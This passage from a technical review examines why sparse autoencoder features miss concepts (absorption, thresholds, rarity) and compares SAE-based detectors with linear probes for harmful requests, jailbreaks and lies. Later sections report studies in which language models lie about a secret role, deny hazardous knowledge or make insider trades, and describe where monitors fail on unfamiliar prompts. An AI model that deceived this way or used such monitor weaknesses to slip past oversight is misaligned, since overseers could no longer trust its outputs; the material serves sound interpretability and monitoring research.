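Zhang and colleagues found that the concept that hides another often only overlaps with it, rather than being a specific case of it as in the "short" example. In one TopK SAE, the main feature for "s" missed 682 test tokens, of which 486 were absorbed. A single feature, for "st", accounted for 306 of the 486. Only 56% of the tokens that activated it started with S, and the others contained "st" elsewhere, as in "RestController". Where the two concepts overlap, on words starting with "st", the SAE used the "st" feature instead of the "s" feature.

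They also report that none of the 7,067 absorbing features was active mainly where the letter's main feature was active. This follows partly from the definition of absorption, in which the main feature is silent where the absorbing one is active. The stronger evidence against a hierarchy is that, in the SAEs with the most absorption, about half of the tokens that activated the absorbing features did not start with the letter.

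Absorption also depends heavily on sparsity. In the TopK SAEs with 65,000 features, the rate was 22–32% at k = 20 to 40, while no TopK SAE with k of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%. But a high k can make features less specific. At k = 640, a letter's main feature was active on at least half of the tokens for about nine different letters, so it rarely missed its own letter but was useless for identifying it.

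Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when a related kind of absorption pays off under an L0 penalty. In this version, the general feature replaces the specific ones. Suppose k concepts from one family, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together, and each differs from the shared "fruit" direction by an amount α. A separate feature for each costs kλ. One shared feature costs λ but leaves a reconstruction error of kα². The shared feature is therefore cheaper when

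λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, this boundary is 0.5 for two active concepts and about 0.31 for five. Above this boundary, the fruit feature activates and the banana feature does not, even on text about bananas.

Some newer designs try to prevent absorption. In the SoftSAE comparison, a Matryoshka SAE had far less absorption than BatchTopK. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a design that learns general and specific features in a hierarchy, where a general feature should be active whenever one of its specific features is. The researchers found that two features being active together isn't enough to show that one is a specific case of the other. One supposedly specific feature was active only where the general feature was weakly active on text unrelated to the general concept. Forcing a general feature to stay on could therefore preserve false activations as well as recover missed cases.

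It is also unclear how reliable absorption scores are for comparing designs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested several SAEBench measures and found two unfit for evaluating SAEs and others noisier than researchers had assumed. He did not test absorption scores because they measure one specific failure rather than overall quality.

### Features that disappear when an adjective is added

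A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so a feature for shovels should be active on the word "shovel" in both "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each. They recorded which features were active on the noun and how many of those switched off when they added adjectives.

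Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's features disappeared. The share rose with the number of adjectives, though the first adjective usually had the largest effect. It was also often higher in later layers. The main results are for a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 3 270M, but losses were similar in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

A feature may disappear because its concept no longer applies. Some features active on "shovel" in the short sentence, for example, may respond to a noun directly after "a", and in "a yellow shovel" the adjective comes between them. That would fit the large effect of the first adjective. Bolik and colleagues did not check whether each lost feature's concept still applied, so the 20–60% is an upper limit on misses.

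Applying the same SAE to the preceding layers showed that about 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active earlier in the model's computation, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower for features lost in early and late layers. The model may have finished using some of these features by the layer where they disappeared.

The researchers then looked at the pre-activations of the features that had been active earlier. On the noun, about 80% fell in what they call the "near-zero" regime, which runs from −θ to θ for a JumpReLU feature. An inactive JumpReLU feature always has a pre-activation of θ or less, so this band includes every inactive reading except those below −θ. With a threshold of 1, readings of 0.99, 0 and −0.99 all count as near zero. The result therefore doesn't show that most of these features only just missed their thresholds. If the readings were spread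 evenly across the band, only 5% would be between 0.9 and 1.

The result does show that the adjective seldom made these readings strongly negative, though this varied between models. For Mistral 7B, almost all the lost features had readings below the near-zero band. The researchers fixed this band at −0.1 to 0.1 for SAEs without learned thresholds. Mistral's SAEs use ReLU, so an inactive feature can't have a positive reading, and only readings between −0.1 and 0 could count as near zero.

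For GPT-2 small, neither the near-zero nor the negative group was large. Most of the remaining readings were probably above 0.1, which is possible for an inactive feature because these SAEs use TopK. That would suggest that other features displaced the inactive ones. Bolik and colleagues note that a TopK SAE can't keep all the noun's features and also add new ones.

### Interference and absorption as explanations for the lost features

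Interference could explain some of the losses, because adding "yellow" might lower the readings of unrelated features. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of SAE directions to the noun's activation vector and counted how many features switched off. In the Gemma models, mixtures with only positive amounts caused losses as large as the real ones in some layers. But these losses occurred mainly in early and middle layers, while real losses tended to grow with depth. In the other models, mixtures of every kind caused large losses, although the real loss rates were similar across all the models.

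They conclude that interference may contribute but can't explain the whole pattern. The simulation could overstate or understate the effect of interference, because each added mixture was as long as the original activation vector and pointed in a random direction, while a real adjective may cause a smaller change in a more particular direction.

Absorption could also contribute if a feature for a more specific phrase fired in place of the feature for the noun. One argument against absorption as the main cause is that Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, showed broadly the same trends as other kinds. However, the Matryoshka SAEs were all for Gemma 3 models and the others were for different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. Training both kinds on the same layer of one model would be a fairer test.

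In toy experiments, Bolik and colleagues trained sufficiently wide ReLU SAEs on artificial data with independent concepts. Combining two concepts mostly preserved the features that each had activated alone, so features need not go silent when concepts are combined. But real nouns and adjectives are not independent, and a model may represent "yellow shovel" as something other than the sum of "yellow" and "shovel".

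It is unknown how many of the lost features were near misses. For the JumpReLU SAEs, dividing each lost feature's pre-activation by its threshold and plotting the ratios would be enough to find out. Bolik and colleagues already used both numbers to sort the features into groups.

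## Are rare concepts more likely to fall below the threshold?

Rarity can cause an SAE to miss a concept in two ways. The SAE may have no feature for the concept, so there is no pre-activation to compare with a threshold. Or it may have a feature whose threshold θ is so high that weaker instances produce no output. There is good evidence that SAEs lack features for many rare concepts. The argument that rare features have higher thresholds rests on a calculation that nobody appears to have checked against a trained SAE's thresholds.

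### Concepts without a feature

*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) reports that the SAEs in Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. Anthropic's study suggested that an SAE might need a billion features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

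That estimate makes sense if concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common concept occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. If an SAE learns concepts in order of frequency, it then needs ten times as many features to reach concepts ten times rarer.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* explains why an SAE would learn them in that order. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and is present on a share p of tokens. Without a feature for it, the SAE has a squared error of 1 whenever the concept occurs. With a feature, the loss is λ instead. The feature therefore lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ). With λ = 0.1, this reduction is 0.09 for a concept on 10% of tokens and 0.00009 for one on 0.01%.

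*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao et al., 2026) shows that SAEs also learn rare features more slowly. With plain gradient descent, the average update to a feature's decoder direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. Correcting an error in that direction therefore takes 1,000 times as long for a feature active on 0.01% of tokens as for one active on 10%. Most SAEs are trained with the Adam optimiser, which rescales updates, but in a simplified calculation this only reduces the ratio to its square root, about 32.

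Vafaii and colleagues tested rare concepts with artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*. Each SAE had 16,384 features, enough for each of the 16,384 concepts to have its own. In one run, a BatchTopK SAE still had an average F1 of only 0.45 across all concepts and 0.30 across the rarest quarter. Nearly 1,600 of its features never activated on a million test samples. Training methods that prevent features from becoming inactive helped substantially. One reserves a place in each batch for every feature's strongest positive reading before BatchTopK fills the remaining places.

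BeFOND rescales the training updates so that rare and common features learn at about the same rate. After 1,000 training steps, it reached an F1 of 0.28 on the rarest quarter, higher than versions with ordinary updates reached after 100,000. But a low F1 can come from a wrong direction or a badly placed cut-off, and these scores don't separate the two.

Making the dictionary larger helps less than the billion-feature estimate might suggest. On Gemma 2 2B, Vafaii and colleagues measured how accurately a single feature could do each of 113 classification tasks. Going from 16,000 to 524,000 features raised average accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and by 1.8 points for BeFOND. This average is weak evidence about rare concepts, though, because the wider SAEs may have gained many rare features that no task tested.

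*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used a dataset in which very few bird photographs show purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that concept showed them. The paper concludes that the SAE had too few examples to learn a dedicated feature. It also found that untrained SAEs matched more human labels as their dictionaries grew, because a larger set of random features is more likely to contain a match by chance. Anyone counting how many rare concepts an SAE covers therefore needs an untrained SAE of the same size for comparison.

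### How much of the activation do missing features explain?

If an SAE lacks features for many concepts, the contributions of those concepts should end up in its reconstruction error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) tried to estimate how much of the error comes from this. They first fitted a linear function to predict the error vector from the original activation vector, which split the error into a linearly predictable part and a nonlinear remainder.

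Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features per token. As the dictionary grew, the linear part shrank while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. They reasoned that the missing features must therefore be in the linear part. Their fitted curves give the following shares of the total variance.

| Features in the SAE | Missing features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
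|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 1 million | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 18.6% |

In an SAE with a million features, missing features account for only about 15% of the unexplained variance. Many concepts could still be missing, because rare concepts contribute very little variance. Suppose 80 equally strong concepts are present on a typical token. If the SAE lacked features for a million others, each present on one token in a million, it would miss one of them per token on average, or about 1% of the variance.

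When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear part seems to contain fewer features that the original SAE missed. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained and learned less interpretable features than one trained on the linear part, which left 54% unexplained.

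Some of the nonlinear error may consist of values that fell below the threshold. When a JumpReLU feature sets a weak but genuine value to zero, the amount lost depends on which side of θ the value falls, and a linear function can't reproduce that. Consistent with this, the nonlinear error was smaller in SAEs with a higher L0. Engels and colleagues also replaced the encoder with a stronger search procedure, and the nonlinear error barely changed. But the search used the same number of active features per token, so it could not have restored many of the discarded values.

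### Training an SAE on a rare subject

Muhamed and colleagues made rare concepts more common in the training data instead of making the dictionary larger. They used a search system and 9,200 tokens of physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text. They then continued training an ordinary ReLU SAE for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on this text.

To measure coverage, they listed the ten tokens that each feature most promotes in the model's output, then checked which tokens from physics papers appeared on any list. The specialised SAE covered many more of the rare tokens than an SAE given the same extra training on general web text. However, a feature that promotes a technical term may not detect the concept the term refers to.

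They also tried a loss that emphasises the worst-reconstructed examples. It replaces the average of the losses L with

(1/t) × log(average of e^(tL))

where a larger t gives more weight to large losses. With t = 2, for example, one token with a loss of 3 among 99 tokens with a loss of 1 gets 36% of the weight in training, instead of 1%. Muhamed and colleagues describe the result as a trade of precision for sensitivity, with broader coverage of rare concepts but less specific features.

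One practical test used specialised SAEs to remove gender information from a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on only male professors and female nurses. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 12.5%. But gender is a common concept, so this shows that specialised features can be useful, not that they catch rare concepts.

The method also requires knowing what to look for. Someone worried about a particular behaviour can collect a few examples and search for more, but can't do that for a behaviour nobody has thought of.

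### A rare feature with a high threshold

This example uses invented numbers. A concept is either present with strength 1 or absent with strength 0, and a feature already points in the right direction. Interference adds normally distributed noise to each reading, with a standard deviation of 0.2, which matches the earlier estimate for 80 random concepts in 2,000 dimensions. The encoder's scale is fixed, and λ = 0.1.

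The resting-point formula for a JumpReLU threshold was

2θ E[a | z = θ] − θ² = λ

Here E[a | z = θ] is simply the probability that the concept is present when the reading equals θ. That probability depends on how common the concept is. A reading of 0.6 is closer to 1 than to 0, but if the concept is absent from 9,999 tokens in 10,000, most readings of 0.6 are still noise. Solving the formula for four frequencies gives

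| Concept present on | Resting threshold | Occurrences missed | Activations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of tokens | 0.567 | 1.5% | 98% |
| 1% | 0.669 | 4.9% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 0.768 | 12% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 0.867 | 25% | 91% |

Each tenfold drop in a concept's frequency raises the threshold by about 0.1. The feature for the rarest concept fails to activate on a quarter of that concept's occurrences, even though they are exactly as strong as those of the most common concept.

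Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 would barely help. The rarest feature's threshold falls only from 0.867 to 0.858, and the feature still misses 24%.

The amount of noise matters far more. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the rarest feature's threshold would settle near 0.59, and the feature would miss only about one occurrence in 50,000. Rarity therefore causes many misses only if the readings for present and absent concepts overlap enough. Researchers have not measured this overlap for most features.

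### Moving the cut-off

Someone monitoring the rarest feature could ignore θ and apply a lower cut-off to its pre-activations. A million tokens contain 100 occurrences of the concept, and different cut-offs would give

| Cut-off | Occurrences caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.867 (learned) | 75 | 7 | 91% |
| 0.684 | 94 | 312 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 98 | 1,350 | 7% |

At a cut-off of 0.6, the feature catches 98% of the occurrences, but about 13 of every 14 detections are false. For the concept that appears on 10% of tokens, about 99% of detections at the same cut-off would be correct.

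The best cut-off depends on how the feature is used. The learned threshold minimises reconstruction error plus λ for each activation, and a reading at that threshold is about as likely to be genuine as not. Suppose the feature is used as an alarm, and missing an occurrence is 100 times as bad as checking a false alarm. An alarm is then worthwhile whenever the concept has at least about a 1% chance of being present, which puts the best cut-off at 0.684. If each alarm instead shuts down a service, a cut-off above the learned one might be better.

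*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* showed that the cut-off of a trained SAE is easy to change. But choosing a cut-off for detection requires labelled examples, which can be hard to collect for a concept that appears on one token in 10,000.

Specialised training would have a similar effect. Suppose a JumpReLU SAE is trained on text in which the rare concept appears on 1% of tokens instead of 0.01%. By the formula, its threshold would be 0.669 instead of 0.867. In a million tokens of general text, the feature would then catch 95 of the concept's 100 occurrences and produce about 410 false alarms.

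Reducing the noise would help without this trade-off. A standard feature takes one reading along a fixed direction, and Vafaii and colleagues prove that when concepts overlap, no function of that reading can in general give the exact probability that a concept is present. Their example is a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof gives no clear evidence, each explanation has a probability of 29%. If the roof is also wet, the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%, although the lawn is equally wet in both cases.

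BeFOND has no encoder. It revises its estimates over several steps, so evidence for one concept can lower the estimate for another that overlaps with it. In the researchers' measurements, it took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. More elaborate inference doesn't always help. *SynthSAEBench* tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. As overlap between concepts increased, these SAEs reconstructed the data better, but their features matched the true concepts less well.

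### Do rare features' thresholds really get this high?

A rare feature's threshold may not reach its resting point, because few readings fall in the narrow window that trains it. In the SAEs of He and colleagues, the window is 0.001 wide and each batch has 20,480 tokens. If a strength of 1 in the example corresponds to 0.1 in the units of those SAEs, the window is 0.01 wide in the example's units. With each threshold at its resting point, the feature for the most common concept would have about ten readings in the window per batch, while the feature for the rarest would have one every 15 batches.

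The rare feature's threshold could still move well away from its starting value. If it starts near zero, it is in the middle of the noise, and around 400 readings per batch fall in the window and push it up quickly. The push weakens as the threshold climbs out of the noise, because fewer readings fall in the window. There are between four and five per batch at 0.6 and one every six batches at 0.8. Adam partly compensates by taking larger steps when signals are rare. Even so, the threshold could easily be below 0.867 when training ends. The feature would then catch more occurrences than the formula predicts and raise more false alarms.

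A threshold that starts high could instead stay too high. If it starts above nearly all of a rare feature's genuine readings, hardly any of them fall in the window to bring the threshold down. Hu and colleagues started theirs at 0.5, compared with 0.001 for Rajamanoharan and colleagues, although the two numbers may not be on the same scale.

The obvious check is to plot each feature's learned threshold against how often the feature is active. Nobody appears to have published this plot, although public JumpReLU SAEs include their thresholds and anyone can count activations by running the model on text.

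Plotting thresholds against how often features are active could mislead in two ways. Lowering a feature's threshold makes it active more often, so frequent features would tend to have low thresholds even if rarity had no effect on training. Features also differ in scale, so raw thresholds aren't directly comparable. A better test would divide each threshold by the feature's typical reading on clear examples, and use labels to measure how often the concept occurs. If the calculation above is right, this ratio should rise as concepts get rarer. If training ends before the thresholds for rare concepts settle, the ratio should depend strongly on the thresholds' starting value, which researchers could test by training two SAEs that differ only in that value.

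### Signals spread over many directions

A concept can also fall below the threshold because its signal is spread weakly over many directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) model the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as the sum of two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", which always lies along the same direction. The other varies with the wording and steps of the argument, and spreads randomly over m orthogonal directions. They assume the SAE has a correct feature for every direction.

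With an L1 penalty, the SAE reduces the cue's strength a by only λ/2. If the varied part has a total strength of b, the share of its squared strength that survives is at most

√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

With b = 1 and λ = 0.2, at most 48% survives when the varied part covers 100 directions, and at most 0.2% when it covers 1,000. A cue of strength 1 is reduced to 0.9 in both cases.

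A fixed threshold has the same effect. If a total strength of 1 is spread over 100 directions, a typical reading is 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 then keeps about 26% of the squared strength, even if the SAE has separate features for the positive and negative sides of each direction. If the same strength is spread over 1,000 directions, that threshold keeps almost nothing. Ma and colleagues prove a similar but weaker result for TopK. With 80 active features and 4,000 directions, their result limits the share kept to 40%, while a direct calculation gives about 14%.

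Their experiments are consistent with this. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. Between 45% and 90% of these became more active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. They then tested 248 of the remaining features by having Gemini 3 Pro write counterexamples, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. A paraphrase counted only if it brought the feature's activation below 5% of its original maximum. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

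The counterexamples came from a deliberate search, so they do not show how often these features fail on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is also limited, because it describes an idealised SAE and explains little about how training proceeds. They also leave open the possibility that many features together represent reasoning.

In their model, a linear probe would also find only the cue, because the varied part has no consistent direction. A probe has an advantage when the signal is weak in each of many features but always has the same pattern. Suppose a rare concept adds 0.1 to the readings of 100 features at right angles to each other, and nothing else affects those readings. If each feature has a threshold of 0.2, they all output zero. A probe along the combined direction reads 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is five times the noise in the earlier example. The SAE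 could also learn a feature for this direction, but it may never do so for a rare concept.

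## How well do thresholded features detect dangerous content and behaviour?

In most published trials, detectors built from SAE features are less accurate than linear probes trained directly on the model's activations. The gap is largest for detectors that use a single feature, and it often grows on unfamiliar text. The threshold probably causes part of the gap, but in several trials other causes fit the results better, such as a concept with no feature of its own, a misleading label or unsuitable training examples.

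### What the scores measure

Most of these trials report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC depends on the SAE's threshold θ, because every example below θ gets the same score of zero. Researchers often call AUROC independent of thresholds because it doesn't depend on a different threshold, the score at which an alarm goes off.

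Suppose a feature outputs zero on all harmless prompts and on 20% of harmful ones. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9. If the missed prompts all have higher pre-activations than the harmless ones, scoring prompts by pre-activation would raise the AUROC to 1. If the missed and harmless prompts have similar pre-activations, the AUROC would stay near 0.9, because the cut-off removed little useful information. The difference between the two AUROCs therefore measures how much the cut-off worsens detection, but most trials report only one of them.

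A detector with a very high AUROC can still make errors once someone chooses an alarm level. In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, linear probes covering only the 4,096 most common concepts had an average AUROC of 0.9999 but an average F1 of 0.974.

### Harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained detectors to recognise prompts in which the user wants help to cause harm, whether or not the model refuses. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts designed to stop a model from refusing. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only for something like a word count. The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings the detectors had not seen.

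The detectors used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature from the Gemma Scope SAEs could not separate even the training prompts well. Extra SAE training on conversations improved the single features, but they still did worse than the probe.

Groups of features did much better. Groups of five or more did nearly as well as the probe, and about 20 features were enough to fit the training data. But these groups lost more accuracy than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a small group of meaningful features to be unaffected by accidental patterns in the training data that a probe might learn.

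To see how much information the SAE had discarded, they also trained a linear probe on its reconstruction of the activation vector. The table shows how much lower this probe's AUROC was than that of a probe trained on the original vector.

| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| With extra training on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

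On familiar prompts, the active features together contain nearly all the information a detector needs. Single features therefore fail there mostly because the SAE splits harmful intent across several features. The improvement from training on conversations fits this explanation. On unfamiliar prompts, the SAE discards useful information. This could be because it lacks the right features, because values fell below the thresholds, or both.

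Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, and its features for accidental patterns may be just as good as those for the real signal. They did not report scores for pre-activations, so their results don't rule out the cut-off as another cause.

Researchers disagree about what the result shows about SAEs. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in an online exchange that even a perfect SAE might not make small groups of features generalise better than an ordinary probe. A reader added that a probe trained on clean labels is the natural tool for a concept that people have defined, but the model may use a slightly different version of that concept. A feature could track the model's version accurately and still score worse than the probe.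 Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied to Marks that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

This dispute matters less to someone who only needs a detector. The probe found a direction in the activations that separates these harmful and harmless prompts almost perfectly, and no single feature corresponded to that direction.

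### A comparison on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested a much wider range of tasks, from judging grammar to recognising front-page headlines. They asked whether SAE features would help someone who already uses validation data to pick the best of five ordinary kinds of classifier. Their main results are for JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B.

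With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE classifier had the best validation score on 14 of 113 tasks, but including SAE classifiers among the methods to choose from slightly lowered the average score on new examples. They gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. In a separate test with up to half of the training labels flipped, they did worse than logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe. The rarest class made up 5% of the examples, so these results provide little evidence about detecting a danger that appears in one prompt in 10,000.

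The interpretability company Goodfire, describing its work on detecting personal data, argues that earlier tests may underestimate SAE features because they mostly used well-defined tasks, good labels and similar training and test data. This is a fair criticism of many benchmarks, but it applies less to the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, who corrupted labels and also tested eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language. The SAE classifiers often generalised worse than logistic regression on these eight datasets too.

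One of these failures came from a feature that responds to the phrase "living room". It had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature activated most strongly in English and not at all in French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore too broad. A lower cut-off would help only if the French phrase produces higher pre-activations than unrelated French text, and the published activations can't show whether it does.

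Choosing features by their descriptions can also mean missing a good detector. The feature that best identified places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Strict cut-offs may explain some of the shortfall. The paper gives last-token scores on 46 datasets for SAEs with an L0 of 68 and 408. On average, the SAE classifiers trail the linear probe by 0.026 at an L0 of 68 and by 0.015 at 408, so letting six times as many features through removes about 40% of the gap. However, *Sparse but Wrong* showed that changing L0 in training also changes the directions that features learn, so the improvement may not come from the cut-off itself.

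### Reading every token

Many of these classifiers use only the features at the last token of a text, where a feature that responded to an earlier word may no longer be active. The usual fix is max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest activation over the whole text.

Max-pooling also makes the threshold less important. If a feature's pre-activation exceeds θ on at least one token, its highest output equals its highest pre-activation. They differ only on texts where the feature never activates. The drawback is that longer texts give a feature more chances to activate falsely. If a feature has a 0.1% chance of activating falsely on each token, independently of the others, it will do so in about 18% of 200-token texts.

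This method gave SAE features their first notable success as safety classifiers. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) describes preliminary work at Anthropic on separating harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. The team trained SAEs with extra biology text, including some SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Pooled features did as well as or slightly better than raw activations on artificial prompts, but slightly worse on prompts written by people.

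The features did best on artificial prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and numbers. They scored 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. But Kantamneni and colleagues point out that max-pooling, which was also used for the raw-activation baseline, makes little sense there. The individual numbers in an activation vector have no particular meaning, so taking the maximum of each one over many tokens mixes unrelated information.

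Kantamneni and colleagues then built a fairer baseline, an attention probe that learns how much weight to give each token and which direction to measure. SAE features had outperformed a last-token probe on 2.2% of datasets without pooling across tokens and 19.6% with it. When the attention probe was added to the baselines, the share fell to 8.7%, because much of the features' apparent advantage had come from using more tokens. On a hate-speech dataset, the last-token probe scored 0.722, the best of six SAE variants 0.788 and the attention probe 0.812.

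In the Anthropic trial, features sometimes did worse than raw activations, but adding the output of a classifier trained on the reconstruction error closed the gap. On its own, that classifier did about as well as classifiers using features or raw activations. The researchers suggest that shrinkage leaves part of every active feature in the error. If so, a classifier could do well on the error even if the SAE had captured the concept.

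### Before and after the cut-off

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between thresholded features and pre-activations. Tillman and Mossing, working at OpenAI, used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with 512,000 features. They trained the SAE with TopK, then applied a single threshold to all features that left an average of 64 active per token.

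Their tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. For each task, they ranked features by how much their average readings differed between the two classes, and usually gave the classifier the top 1,000.

With max-pooling, the classifier performed about as well on outputs as on pre-activations. We would expect this if at least one useful feature crosses its threshold somewhere in most texts. The result suggests that thresholds reduce a detector's performance only slightly when it reads many features over a whole passage.

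For sentiment, by contrast, reading SAE features only at the last token worked better than pooling them across tokens, probably because the last token summarises the opinion and earlier tokens mostly add noise. A classifier on last-token pre-activations did about as well as an ordinary linear probe.

The match with the linear probe has a simple mathematical explanation. The pre-activations are Wx + b, so a linear classifier that adds up 1,000 of them with weights v computes

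v · (Wx + b) = (Wᵀv) · x + constant

A linear classifier trained on pre-activations is a linear probe on the activation vector x, with direction Wᵀv, where W is the encoder matrix and v is the classifier's weight vector. With enough features to combine, it can use almost any useful direction. Its success shows that the information is in x, but not that any particular feature narrowly missed its threshold.

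Pooled features generally did better than ordinary last-token probes on the other three tasks. For harassment, ten features were nearly enough when there were many training examples. When the researchers trained on English and tested on other languages, pooled features generalised worse than the ordinary probe, the opposite of the Anthropic result. When they trained on single messages and tested on conversations, the methods performed more similarly. The two laboratories used different concepts, models and SAE training data, so their disagreement over languages has no obvious single cause.

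### Detecting lies

Deception is harder to test for than harmful requests because the same sentence can be honest or a lie depending on what the model knows. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a role-playing game. The model has a secret role, other players ask which side it is on, and admitting the truth will probably make it lose. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

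With Gemma Scope SAEs, most features whose labels mentioned deception did not activate during these lies, including those labelled "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech". Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. The researchers took the lack of activation as evidence that automatic labels fail to identify features for strategic dishonesty.

That conclusion is more plausible than a problem with the cut-off, though the experiment didn't measure pre-activations. A feature that is active on news stories about betrayal may detect the topic, in which case it wouldn't necessarily respond when a model calmly states a falsehood about its role in a game.

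The researchers also adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying. This is only weak evidence that the features are unrelated to lying, because turning down a feature that is already inactive may change very little, and turning up a feature that does represent deception is unlikely to make a model honest.

In a second experiment, they used 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading from a model. Plots combining many features separated responses that made the trade from refusals. But the most distinctive features concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These features may have detected what the response was about, since making a trade and refusing one require different words. The researchers present these results as preliminary and did not test whether the separation could be used to detect such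 trades in new examples.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared SAE features with full activation vectors more systematically, using Gemma 2 27B and a JumpReLU SAE with 131,000 features. They trained detectors on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four kinds of lie that were not in the training data. The table gives results for logistic regression, with sensitivity measured when the detector flags a lie at an estimated probability of 50%.

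| Kind of lie | AUROC, activations | AUROC, SAE | Sensitivity, activations | Sensitivity, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself in a persuasion game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Wrong answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

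Neither method works well. The detector in the first row has a sensitivity of 0.93, but its AUROC of 0.67 implies that it probably flagged more than half of the honest answers too. In the last row, both detectors tend to give lies lower scores than honest answers, so changing the detection threshold could not make them useful.

The poor results in the table seem to come mainly from training on the wrong kinds of lie, rather than from the cut-off. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model after each answer whether it had been deceptive and filled in "No" as its reply. For each dataset, they trained a new probe on half of the resulting activations and tested it on the other half. These probes scored 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79 on the full activations, and 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.76 on the SAE features. The thresholds removed most readings, but the rest contained nearly as much usable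 information as the full activations.

Results for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, are similar to those for harmful requests. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a probe on SAE features from Gemma 2 models was less accurate than one on the raw activations. But the SAE probe was easier to understand because it relied on a few features with large weights.

### What a silent feature shows in an audit

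Laboratories also use features to investigate a model's behaviour without setting up automatic alarms. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe this as routine at Anthropic. Researchers look at which features are active on transcripts of interest, guess what the model may be representing, and test the guess by steering, which means changing a feature's strength and watching the output.

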